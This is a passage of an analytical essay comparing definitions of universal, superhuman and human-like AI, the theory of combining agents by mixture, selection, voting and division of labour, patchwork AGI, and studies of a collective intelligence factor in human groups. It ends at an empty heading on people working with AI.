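In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) distinguish human-like from universal AI but accept that one system could be both. Many researchers who want general AI build *cognitive architectures*, which combine modules for functions such as perception, memory and attention, often modelled on the human mind. These systems are fairly efficient but not universal, because their learning methods can find only certain kinds of pattern. AIXI and similar models are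 universal but too inefficient to be practical. A direct search for a program that explains a million-bit picture, for example, would have to consider far more than 10^100,000 alternatives.

A universal design does not guarantee good results against every opponent. Potapov and colleagues imagine two copies of AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited resources, playing repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The copy with more computing power wins, whereas an agent that chose at random would draw against it on average.

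One proposal is to start with a universal agent and add human abilities as a "cognitive bias", meaning prior knowledge and shortcuts that speed up its search without ruling anything out. Planning, for example, lets an agent reuse the results of earlier searches instead of starting again at every step. On this view, human-like abilities help a universal agent work efficiently in the world people live in.

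Potapov and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that no combination of non-universal functions can produce universal intelligence. A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. The table alone can store only a limited amount and the tape alone does nothing, but together they can carry out any computation. The claim is true of a system that only chooses among a fixed set of limited learners, since it will miss any pattern that all of them miss.

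### Learning, doing and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues classify definitions of AGI on two axes. One axis runs from AI that can already do tasks to AI that can learn them. The other is the scope of those tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They find three clusters of definitions. "Adaptive Generalists" learn efficiently in open-ended environments, "Cognitive Mirrors" reproduce human mental abilities, and "Economic Engines" do useful paid work.

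"Anything important" and "anything humans can do" overlap, but neither contains the other, so the scopes do not form a simple scale from wide to narrow. For example, detecting signs of smoking in a retina is important but humans cannot do it, while reciting the alphabet backwards is unimportant but humans can do it.

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition to describe something feasible, to be consistent and to allow people to measure progress. They assess seven well-known definitions in a table and conclude that all of them fail. One definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", appears twice, credited once to Morris and colleagues and once to OpenAI. It comes from OpenAI's charter. Morris and colleagues quote it as OpenAI's and criticise it, so the table credits them with a definition they do not hold.

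The table also rejects Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter define a measurement, which can make sense even if no agent scores highly on it.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as an alternative goal for the field. It must be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of adapting to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't have to perform these tasks before it has learned them. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

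Nothing could meet this definition if it is taken literally. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can exceed them at it. Elsewhere in the paper, the requirement covers only "anything important" that people can do, but people also do some important tasks perfectly, such as adding two small numbers. A better definition would require the system to match people at such tasks and exceed them at the rest.

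The proposed measure, speed of learning, also differs from the definition. A system that learned every task quickly but never passed the level of a good amateur would score well on the measure but not meet the definition. Speed is therefore a useful measure only alongside the level the system eventually reaches.

Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, yet their definition requires one system to be able to learn both tasks. These claims are compatible if the adaptable system trains a separate specialist for each task, much as Chollet's intelligent system produces separate skill programs.

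### Three sharper definitions

The published taxonomies use different definitions, so they can't show exactly which categories overlap. The comparison below uses one strict definition of each.

An agent is *universal* if its own method of learning, given unlimited time, memory and practice, would eventually bring it close to the best result any program could achieve on every computable task that it can restart at will. The definition covers only restartable tasks because no agent can reliably learn a task where one wrong move makes success impossible and nothing indicates which move is wrong.

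An agent is *superhuman* if it does at least as well as the best person on every mental task that people can do or learn in a lifetime, and takes no longer. It must also do far better than people wherever they fall well short of the best possible result. The comparison is with individuals, so this definition is less demanding than one based on large organisations.

An agent is *human-like*, whatever its overall ability, if it resembles people about as closely as they resemble each other in which tasks they find easy or hard and what kinds of mistakes they make. "Human-level" would be less useful here because its overlap with "superhuman" depends only on how the term is defined. Every superhuman agent is human-level if the term means "at least as good as people", and none is if it means "about as good".

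### The eight regions

An agent may or may not meet each definition, so there are eight possible combinations:

| Universal | Superhuman | Human-like | Candidate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Chess engine | Occupied |
| No | No | Yes | Person | Occupied |
| No | Yes | No | System that beats people at every human task but can't learn some computable ones | Hypothetical |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fast emulation of an exceptional brain | Hypothetical, possibly empty |
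| Yes | No | No | Exhaustive program search | Occupied, if memory is unlimited |
| Yes | No | Yes | Immortal person who carries out that search on paper | Hypothetical |
| Yes | Yes | No | Superhuman system with a program search in reserve | Hypothetical |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast brain emulation with the same reserve | Hypothetical, possibly empty |

A chess engine meets none of the definitions, although it beats everyone at chess. Today's language models probably don't meet any either, because their abilities are very uneven and they make mistakes that people would not. A person is human-like but not superhuman. The table counts an unaided person as not universal, but if Hassabis is right that a brain could learn anything computable, people belong in the row with the immortal person.

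An exhaustive search through all programs is universal but useless for most purposes. It begins by giving each of the shortest programs a few trials, with a time limit so that a program that never finishes can't hold up the rest. As it adds longer programs, it gives the earlier ones more trials and more time. It always uses the program with the best average result so far. On any task it can restart, it eventually finds a program that is close to the best and tests it often enough to prefer it.

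A search that eventually succeeds can still take a very long time. At a billion programs per second, with one trial each, it would get through every 40-bit program in about 18 minutes, but every 100-bit program would take about 40 trillion years, and 100 bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary text. Faster computers would not solve the whole problem, because many tasks also require action in the real world. Potapov and colleagues think an agent that started with no knowledge of the world would probably have to repeat the whole of evolution to get enough experience, even if it used its computing power perfectly.

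A person with unlimited paper and an endless life could use the same method, since the instructions are short enough to memorise. They would become universal without getting any better at ordinary tasks.

These agents are universal without being superhuman only because the definition of "superhuman" includes a time limit. Given enough time, a universal agent would do at least as well as people on every task it could restart. Yampolskiy's claim that nothing ranks above AGI is therefore much more plausible if time doesn't matter.

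A system could be superhuman without being universal if its learning method considered only rules that finish within a fixed number of steps. If that limit were far above what a brain could carry out in a lifetime, it would not hurt the system's performance on human tasks, but the system would never learn a task that needed more steps. A model frozen after training would not count as superhuman, however many tasks it had mastered, because people can also learn unfamiliar games.

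This region would be empty if "human tasks" included everything people could learn with unlimited time and if Hassabis is right about the brain. A system that matched people at every such task would then have to be universal.

**Superhuman and universal.** In theory, a superhuman system would be easy to make universal. It could spend 1% of its time on an exhaustive search through programs and switch to any that did better than its usual methods. It would remain superhuman, because losing 1% of its time would barely reduce a large lead. Potapov and colleagues similarly expect the universal core of a practical system to be "almost invisible" beneath its knowledge and shortcuts. Two superhuman systems, one universal and one not, could therefore behave almost identically for longer than the age of the universe.

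AIXI does not clearly meet this definition of "universal", because with unlucky starting weights it may never find the best policy. To be superhuman from the start, it would also need the kind of knowledge people already have.

**Superhuman and human-like.** A fast brain emulation is the obvious candidate for this overlap, but it might not be superhuman, because speed does not always make up for a lack of talent. An emulation of an ordinary person might never match the best novelist, and that one failure would disqualify it. Even an emulation of an exceptional person would have to match the best mathematician, composer and chess player.

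The two definitions are also hard to satisfy together, because a superhuman system has to do far better than people where they do badly, while a human-like one has to share their weaknesses. A system can meet both if it is better than people at everything but still finds the same tasks relatively hard. But a system that made no mistakes on human tasks would have no pattern of mistakes to compare with theirs. An examiner would need harder tasks to tell whether it was human-like, and people might fail all of those. The overlap is therefore probably small, and it shrinks as systems improve.

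### Better on average

Many writers use a looser standard than "better at everything". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) contrasts a superintelligence with a "savant", a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. In its example, the savant beats humans in two of 20 domains and the superintelligence beats them in 17. That superintelligence doesn't meet the strict definition because it doesn't beat humans in the other three domains, but it could still be far ahead of them on average.

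If "superhuman" required only a higher average score across tasks than any person's, the fast emulation of an ordinary person would probably qualify, since extra time helps with most tasks and the best novelist could beat it only at novels. The chess engine still would not qualify, unless chess counted for most of the average.

A mediocre generalist could also qualify. Suppose there are 100 professions, and each person scores 90 in their own and 10 in every other, for an average of about 11. A system that scored 50 in every profession would have a much higher average than any person, even though specialists would beat it in every profession. Under this standard, a system that only matched the median professional in each field would count as superhuman. AGI and superintelligence would then be almost the same thing, but only because the standard for superintelligence was lower.

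Yampolskiy made a related argument in 2020. AI systems could already translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry. He argued that one agent with all these abilities would outperform any individual on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. The size of the machine's lead depends heavily on how one counts the problems. Among 200 languages there are 39,800 combinations of a source and a target language, and a person who speaks three of them can manage six. The lead is therefore enormous if each combination counts as a separate task, but much smaller if translation counts as a single task.

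The argument is stronger now than it was in 2020. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and has found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. No individual has such a range of expertise. The best current systems may therefore already be superhuman under the average standard, depending on how much weight it gives to tasks they still do badly. They don't meet the strict standard, because it rules out any system that does even one task badly.

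Averaging also makes the boundary of universality unclear. The Legg–Hutter score gives little weight to complicated environments, so a system that could never learn the most complicated ones might lose only a tiny part of the possible score. Its designers could make that loss as small as they liked by raising the limit on what the system can learn. A superhuman system that is not universal would then differ from a universal one only in degree, and someone would have to choose the score at which universality begins.

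## What does theory say happens when agents are combined?

One weak ability can keep a system out of a category, and another system may have the ability it lacks. Suppose a translation program succeeds at 90% of translation tasks and 30% of arithmetic tasks, while an accounting program does the reverse. If human level is 50% on each kind of task, neither program is human-level. Whether the two together are human-level depends on how they are combined.

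A *weighted mixture* picks one member at random, according to the weights, and lets it act for the whole interaction. *Task-by-task selection* gives each task to the member best at it. In *voting*, every member answers the same question and the majority's answer wins. In a *division of labour*, members do different parts of one task and pass their results to each other. On any single task, a mixture can't beat the member best at it, perfect selection matches that member, and voting and division of labour can sometimes beat every member.

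### Weighted mixtures

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine artificial agents. A lottery with fixed probabilities picks one agent at the start of each interaction, and that agent makes every decision until the interaction ends.

Their main theorem is that the mixture's expected reward in any environment is the weighted average of its members' expected rewards. The same is true of the Legg–Hutter score, and of any other score that is a weighted sum of expected rewards across environments. If two agents score 0.2 and 0.6, their mixture scores somewhere between, depending on the weights, so it can't beat the better agent. The members' weaknesses also can't combine to pull the score below the weighted average.

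An equal mixture of the translator and the accountant has an expected score of (0.9 + 0.3)/2, or 0.6, on each task. Each program alone also averages 0.6 across the two tasks.

The theorem depends on drawing an agent only once per game. Suppose a game awards one point for turning the same way ten times in a row. An agent that always turns left scores the point, and so do an agent that always turns right and a mixture of the two. If a fair lottery instead chose between the two agents before every move, they would score the point in only one game in 512 on average. Redrawing can also help. If a game awards a point for one left turn and one right turn, in either order, in two moves, both agents and their mixture score nothing, but redrawing scores the point half the time.

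A programmer could easily write a program that draws a member when it starts and remembers the result. The formal theory makes this harder, because there an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, with no memory in which to store the result of a lottery. Alexander and colleagues get around this by having the mixture infer from its own past actions which member is probably in charge. If wᵢ is the weight of member i, and Pᵢ(h) is the probability that this member would have taken all the actions in the history h, the mixture takes action a next with probability

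Σ wᵢPᵢ(ha) / Σ wᵢPᵢ(h)

For example, suppose one member turns left 90% of the time, the other turns left 30% of the time, and they have equal weights. The probability that the mixture's first turn is to the left is 60%. After a left turn, there is a 75% chance that the first member is in charge, and the probability of a second left turn is also 75%. The probability of two left turns in a row is therefore 45%. Choosing one member by lottery at the start would give the same result, because half of 81% plus half of 9% is 45%.

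### What mixing does to the categories

The mixture of the translator and the accountant reaches human level on both tasks, although neither member does. This holds whenever the translator is chosen with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The mixture spreads its members' successes more evenly across the two tasks, but its average is no higher than theirs.

Each run still uses only one flawed program. A client who needs a letter translated and a bill added up in the same session gets both done correctly only 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3), whichever program the lottery picks. An agent with a 60% chance at each task in every session would get both right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). An examiner who averages over many sessions would call the mixture human-level, even though no client deals with a human-level agent. A definition of "human-level" should therefore specify whether its standard applies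 to the average over runs or to each run.

If the standard is a minimum average across tasks, mixing can't help, because no mixture has a higher average than its best member. More generally, Alexander and colleagues prove that a single environment can give every agent inside a category a higher reward than every agent outside it only if mixing agents on one side of the category's boundary never produces an agent on the other. The category "human-level on both tasks" doesn't meet this condition.

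A pass mark on a weighted average can't replace the requirement for each task either. An agent that scores 0.5 on both tasks is human-level, and its average is 0.5 whatever the weights. The translator and the accountant are not human-level, but their weighted averages always add up to 1.2, so at least one of them averages 0.6 or more and would meet any pass mark that the human-level agent meets.

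Alexander and colleagues also show that an agent never needs randomness to get a high weighted score. Suppose an agent turns left with probability 60% at some point. It performs exactly like an equal mixture of two agents that turn left there with probabilities 59% and 61% but otherwise behave the same way. Its score is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better. Randomness can still help an agent to meet a minimum on every task, as it does for the translator and the accountant.

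A mixture of agents is universal only if every member is, because the mixture falls short of the best possible result wherever any member does. Similarly, at tasks that people already do perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, a mixture is superhuman only if every member is perfect.

Mixing agents can also make a system look human-like when it isn't. If people typically score about 0.6 on both tasks, the mixture's average profile resembles theirs, even though no ordinary person has the profile of any of its members.

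### Selecting an agent for each task

If a reliable selector gives every translation to the translator and every sum to the accountant, the pair scores 0.9 on both tasks. The theorem about mixtures doesn't apply, because the choice of agent now depends on the task.

A selector that picks the right program with probability p scores 0.3 + 0.6p on each task. If it guesses, it does no better than the equal mixture. It needs to be right only a third of the time to reach human level, but if the best person scored 0.85 on both tasks, it would need to be right 11 times in 12 to match that person. The pair's score depends on the selector even though the two programs stay the same, so testing each program alone can't show how capable the pair is.

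Selection can therefore make a human-level or even superhuman system out of narrow ones, provided that some member is good enough at each task and the selector can recognise the task. Yampolskiy observes that people can't easily transfer their abilities to one another to create a single person with all of them, whereas AI systems could in theory do this. The combined system would be less human-like, since no person is the best translator, accountant and chess player at once.

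A selector can also make a team universal with only one universal member, if the selector can restart the task and keeps giving that member enough trials. Choosing among only limited learners does not make the team universal.

### Stronger members, weaker team

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, asks when replacing both members of a team with more intelligent agents makes the team more intelligent. One kind of team in the paper uses a simple selector. Environments send their observations as numbers. If the first number is even, the team acts as its first member for the whole interaction, and if it is odd, the team acts as its second member.

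Alexander compares agents by treating environments as voters in an election. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, however small the margin. An *ultrafilter* is a rule that decides which groups of environments are large or important enough to win. Either a group or its complement wins, any group that contains a winning group also wins, and the environments shared by two winning groups form a winning group. With finitely many environments, such a rule always makes one of them a dictator, which is a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem. With infinitely many, there are rules without a dictator, but logicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly. The method is therefore useful only for proving theorems.

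Under any such rule, two better members make a better team. But Alexander proves that the team always ties with one of its members. Either the environments with an even first number are a winning group or those with an odd first number are. The team behaves exactly like one of its members throughout the winning group, and the other environments don't affect the result. If the team could tell from the numbers which task it faced, the perfect selector that scores 0.9 on both tasks would only tie with the translator or the accountant. This tie has more to do with the election than with teamwork, because an average would count the improvement on both tasks.

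If the size of the reward matters, as it does in the Legg–Hutter score, a team of stronger agents can score lower than a team of weaker ones. Alexander describes how this could happen, and the invented scores below give an example.

| | Even first number | Odd first number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Strong agent B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Weak agent C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
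| Weak agent D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Team of C and D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A and B are much better agents than C and D, but the selector gives each of them the environments it is worse at. If A and B swapped environments, their team would score 0.9.

Alexander leaves open whether stronger members always make stronger teams under the Legg–Hutter score. They don't always, even when the weaker member of one team is more intelligent than the stronger member of the other, as in the table. An agent can follow one policy after an even first number and an unrelated policy after an odd one, and the Legg–Hutter score adds up the results of the two. One can therefore construct four agents whose scores follow the pattern in the table, though with smaller differences. Alexander also asks the question about other measures of intelligence, including one by Bill Hibbard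 that uses a hierarchy of environments. The argument doesn't settle the question for Hibbard's measure, because it relies on the score being a sum.

### Voting

In a mixture or a selected team, one member does each task, whereas in a vote all the members do it and their errors can cancel out. The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability 0.784, which is the sum of the probabilities that all three voters are right (0.343) and that exactly two are (0.441). With 11 such voters, the probability rises to about 0.92.

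When a question has only one wrong answer, voters who are each right less than half the time do worse by majority vote than alone. If each of the three is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, and with 11 voters the probability falls to about 0.25. But if a question has so many wrong answers that mistaken voters never agree, and a random draw settles three-way ties, three voters who are each right 40% of the time are right about 50% of the time together.

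Voting can therefore let a group reach a threshold that no member reaches alone, even on a single task. If the best person were right 75% of the time, three independent programs that were each right 70% of the time would beat that person by majority vote, but no mixture or selection of them could.

Voting doesn't always help when members have different strengths. Suppose two copies of the translator and one accountant vote on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The group is right about 86% of the time on translation but only 47% on arithmetic, where the two translators often outvote the accountant, so it just misses human level. A mixture with the same proportions would score 70% on translation and 50% on arithmetic, which just reaches human level.

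Real voters rarely make independent errors, especially if they are copies of one program. Suppose three voters answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and each gets seven right. The majority's score depends on which questions each voter gets wrong.

| Pattern of errors | Majority's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No two voters miss the same question | 10 |
| All three miss the same three questions | 7 |
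| Two voters at a time miss the same question, as often as possible | 6 |

In the last case, the voters make nine errors in total. Eight of these errors fall in pairs on four questions, so the majority gets those four wrong. Voting can make a group less accurate than each of its members, even when every member is right more often than not.

Genewein and colleagues leave open the question of how much identical language models can gain from working together, even if they start with different instructions. They also warn of "persuasion cascades", in which agents in a network convince one another of something. If agents talk before they vote, one agent's confident mistake can spread to the whole group.

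### Dividing a task

Some tasks need more than one ability. Suppose a client wants a foreign invoice translated and its figures checked, and the job succeeds only if both parts are right.

| Arrangement | Translation | Arithmetic | Both parts of the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator alone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Accountant alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Equal mixture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Perfect selection of one program per job | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
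| Division of labour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Selection doesn't help with the invoice because it gives the whole job to one program. If the translator does the first part and passes the result to the accountant, the pair succeeds three times as often as either program alone.

Communication between agents can introduce errors. If one handover in ten garbles the figures, the success rate falls from 81% to about 73%. Errors also build up over long chains, so a job with ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only 35% of the time unless someone checks the work along the way.

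Division of labour can also change what a system can compute, as with the rule table and tape of a Turing machine. Agents that only vote or take turns don't gain this kind of ability.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that the first AGI may be a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis. The agents would send each task to whichever of them had the best skills or tools for it, and split up tasks that none of them could do alone. In the paper's example of producing a financial report, one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and income figures, and a third runs code to analyse trends. A coordinating agent, or *orchestrator*, assigns this work and writes the summary.

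Their argument is mainly economic. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for specialists. The market's growth depends on the cost of finding, connecting and checking these agents. If a specialist saves a company $4 per job but costs $5 per job to set up and supervise, the company will use the general model. Common standards for communication between agents could lower this cost and quickly make the network much denser.

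A patchwork AGI could also appear suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator. Suppose a network has 100 specialists, and each succeeds 90% of the time at its own task and 10% of the time at the others. An orchestrator that picks the right specialist 45% of the time gives the network a score of 0.46 on every task. If it improves to 55%, the score rises to 0.54, and the network passes a human level of 0.5 on all 100 tasks at once, even though no specialist has changed. The network can therefore change category suddenly when its performance has risen by only eight percentage points.

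*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which coordination can start abruptly. Agents that share a codebase or a limited supply of computing power interfere with each other if they all do the same thing. They do better by taking complementary roles, such as coder and reviewer, even if nobody assigns the roles. An operator can trigger this coordination by improving the routing or reducing noise in the agents' messages, and tests of individual agents won't detect the change. In the model, crude agents can sustain a coder and a reviewer but not a whole organisation.

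It may be hard to tell when a patchwork AGI exists. Tomašev and colleagues propose checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of mental work to count as general. The translator and the accountant pass the first part of this test if they handle invoices reliably, but they fail the second because invoices are too narrow a task. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest watching for stable groups of agents that exchange large amounts of information, because general ability may emerge gradually without a clear starting point.

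The network might include people, which Tomašev and colleagues admit could make the idea trivial, since any group with a person in it can do what that person can do. They would still count a network as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if it set its own goals, coordinated the work, and gave people only narrow specialist jobs or physical tasks. This distinction is reasonable for deciding who is in control, but the machines alone are not an AGI if the network depends on a person for a mental task that none of them can do.

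### Group agents

Some groups do more than combine their members' skills. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent with its own beliefs and goals. Suppose three engineers have to decide whether to build a bridge, which they should do only if it is both safe and affordable. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but unsafe. Two of the three think it is safe and two think it is affordable, so a committee that votes on each point separately and then applies the rule will build the bridge, although two of its three members are against it.

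Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence might arise from many AGIs that form automated corporations or trade in markets. Prices and auctions could coordinate very large numbers of agents even if no agent understood the whole system. Such a system would resemble what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence.

AI groups might also need less hierarchy than human ones. If each manager can supervise ten people, an organisation with 10,000 workers needs four levels above them, including the chief executive. If each level passes on 95% of a report correctly, about 81% of it reaches the top. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would avoid most of this loss. But such an organisation would depend heavily on one decision maker, so it would have fewer independent judgements to correct that agent's mistakes.

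According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups seem to gain intelligence mainly from working in parallel and having specialists. Today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel. Their "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, so they have fewer complementary skills to combine.

If AI systems did specialise more deeply, the gains could grow over time. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human history and note that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Specialisation saves resources, which a group can use to support more members and narrower specialities. A group that freed 10% of its resources each year and used them all to grow would double in size in a little over seven years. But coordination would become harder, and Genewein and colleagues don't know how large a role this process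 will play in AI progress.

### Can a person add anything to an AGI?

Yampolskiy claims that adding human-level AI to an AGI "adds nothing" and concludes that a person who merged with an AGI would become a useless bottleneck. If the first claim is about what the pair can learn, it follows from his definition of an AGI as a system that can learn anything any agent can. If "AGI" means only a system about as capable as the median person, the claim is false, because an expert could add a skill the system lacked.

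Even an AGI that is better than a person at everything can get more done with that person's help. The economist David Ricardo explained the principle, *comparative advantage*, in 1817. Suppose a machine can design 100 parts or write 20 reports an hour, while a person can design one part or write four reports. Both are available for ten hours a day, and their employer needs 100 reports a day and as many parts as possible. The machine alone spends five hours on reports and designs 500 parts. If the person writes 40 of the reports, the machine needs only three hours for the rest and can design 700 parts. The person is worse at both jobs but adds 200 parts a day by freeing the machine to spend two more hours on design.

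This works only if machine time is scarce. The person saves two hours of machine time a day, so the benefit disappears if explaining the work and checking it takes the machine more than two hours. If the employer could rent two more machine hours, the person's work would be worth no more than the rent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, two machine hours that cost $100 today would cost about 10 cents in five years. A person with a comparative advantage can therefore add something and still be unable to earn a living from it.

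Output also depends on how the work is arranged. In the example, the person and the machine work side by side. If the person instead had to approve every part and could check only ten an hour, the pair would produce ten parts an hour instead of 100. Yampolskiy's description of the person as a bottleneck fits this second arrangement, which may be what he expects in a merged human and machine. It doesn't show that people add nothing in other arrangements, and an employer might accept lower output in return for human control.

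### Universal agents that meet each other

In all of these combinations, the agents share a task. Agents can also meet while pursuing their own goals, and each is then part of the other's environment. The original theory of AIXI doesn't cover a meeting between two AIXIs. AIXI's hypotheses include only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI, so they don't include a world that contains another AIXI.

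Simply adding the missing worlds doesn't work. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies the other might use, and each works out the best reply. The first player's reply may not be on the second player's list. If the second player adds it, their beliefs change, and so does their best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Researchers call this the *grain-of-truth problem*, because each player needs to give the truth some probability. Solving it requires a set of hypotheses that already includes the agents who reason with that set.

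One solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program consults the device itself. A program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering such queries at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that some reflective oracle is "limit-computable", meaning that a program can compute a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers, although it may never be able to determine how close they are.

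*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this work. Its agents consider whole universes that include themselves and predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Versions of AIXI built this way can predict one another consistently. The paper proves that their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs.

An agent can act differently when it predicts its own behavior as well as its environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to defect, since that earns more whatever the other player does. But an embedded agent playing against an exact copy of itself treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do.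 It expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it also cooperates with an inexact copy if it thinks there is more than a 5 in 7 chance that they will both make the same choice.

Supporters of *causal decision theory* dispute this reasoning. They argue that an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so the agent should still defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends the other view, *evidential decision theory*, partly by appeal to Occam's razor. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of one such agent takes only slightly more than 1,000. An agent that favours simple universes will therefore expect to meet others like itself. The paper proves that beliefs of this kind always link an agent's own behaviour to its environment in some way, whichever universal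 machine is used to measure simplicity.

Universal agents don't necessarily make a successful group. Two universal agents that follow causal decision theory would earn 1 point each in the prisoner's dilemma, while two trivial programs that always cooperate would earn 3 each. The equilibrium in the theorem is also relative to the agents' beliefs, which may be wrong about actions they never try. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter can still trap an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. With an unlucky choice of universal machine, such an agent may never settle on the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, even if the true universe is among its hypotheses.

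## What have experiments on combined agents found?

In theory, a team's performance depends on who does which task, how reliably the team identifies the best member for each one, and how often members make the same mistakes. Researchers have tested groups of people, people working with AI, and teams of AI agents. A team may do better than its average member but worse than its best one, so a fair test compares the team with its best member working alone. A fair test of AI agents also gives the single agent as much computing power as the whole team uses.

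### A collective intelligence factor

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a group counterpart of the g factor in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.28 on average, and one factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variance. Each group then played checkers against a computer. Their results correlated at 0.52 with *c*, but at 0.18 with the members' average intelligence and 0.13 with that of the most intelligent member.

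They repeated the experiment with 152 groups of two to five people and found a similar factor. It again predicted performance on a separate task, in architectural design, better than the members' individual intelligence did. Groups tended to have a higher c if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, or if they shared the conversation more evenly. Groups with more women also had a higher c, largely because women did better on the emotion test.

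The 43% is within the 30–50% range that Woolley and colleagues give for individual intelligence tests, but the figure depends on the number of tasks. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.28, the first component explains 42% of the variance with five tasks and 35% with ten.

The weak results for members' intelligence also need careful interpretation, because random assignment makes average intelligence vary less between groups than intelligence varies between individuals. Among 63 people who did the design task alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, average intelligence correlated with performance at only 0.18. But even if an extra point of average intelligence raised the score of a group of three as much as an extra point did for an individual, and luck mattered just as much, the correlation would fall from 0.33 to about 0.20.

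*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, c. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of its c, followed by the members' individual skill and then the make-up of the group. Individual ability therefore matters more than the 2010 results suggested.

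### Doubts about the factor

*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that the data did not support a general factor explaining much of the variation across a wide range of tasks. Another critical review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), covered 19 samples. Every attempt to reproduce the factor that involved Woolley or her co-authors succeeded. Other researchers had collected seven of the samples, and all their attempts failed partly or completely.

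The analysis by Riedl and colleagues does not resolve the worry about independence, because Woolley and one of her 2010 co-authors took part in it. Rowe and colleagues also point out that studies rarely reported randomising the order of the tasks. If a group did them all in one session and its members got tired or fell out, its later scores could drop together even if groups had no general ability.

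Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on separate tasks, across eight samples with 857 groups. This is half the correlation in the checkers experiment, and about the same as the correlation of 0.28 that older meta-analyses found between a group's performance and its members' average IQ. But in the few studies of c that also measured IQ, average IQ correlated with performance at only 0.06 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.20).

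Researchers disagree even more about whether c just measures members' intelligence. In the combined 2010 data, average intelligence correlated with c at 0.15, or about 2% of the variance. By contrast, *High-performing teams* cites work by Bates and Gupta in which average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

Results for online groups conflict too. LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better* describes a study that found no general factor in groups using a text-based tool. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that one factor accounted for 49% of the variance in groups that met in person and 41% in groups that communicated only by text.

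In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analyzed a dataset the same size as that of Riedl and colleagues and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors. According to the title, these are collective memory, attention and reasoning. As with g, a correlation between performance on different tasks does not show that a single ability causes it.

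The groups in these experiments could vote, divide the work or defer to one member, so they used several forms of combination. c compares groups with one another, not with their members. The 2010 paper does not report whether groups produced better designs than the 63 individuals, or than their own best members would have produced alone. A group with a high c could therefore be worse than one of its members at every task, and these results do not show that any group rose from below expert level to above it.

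### People working with AI

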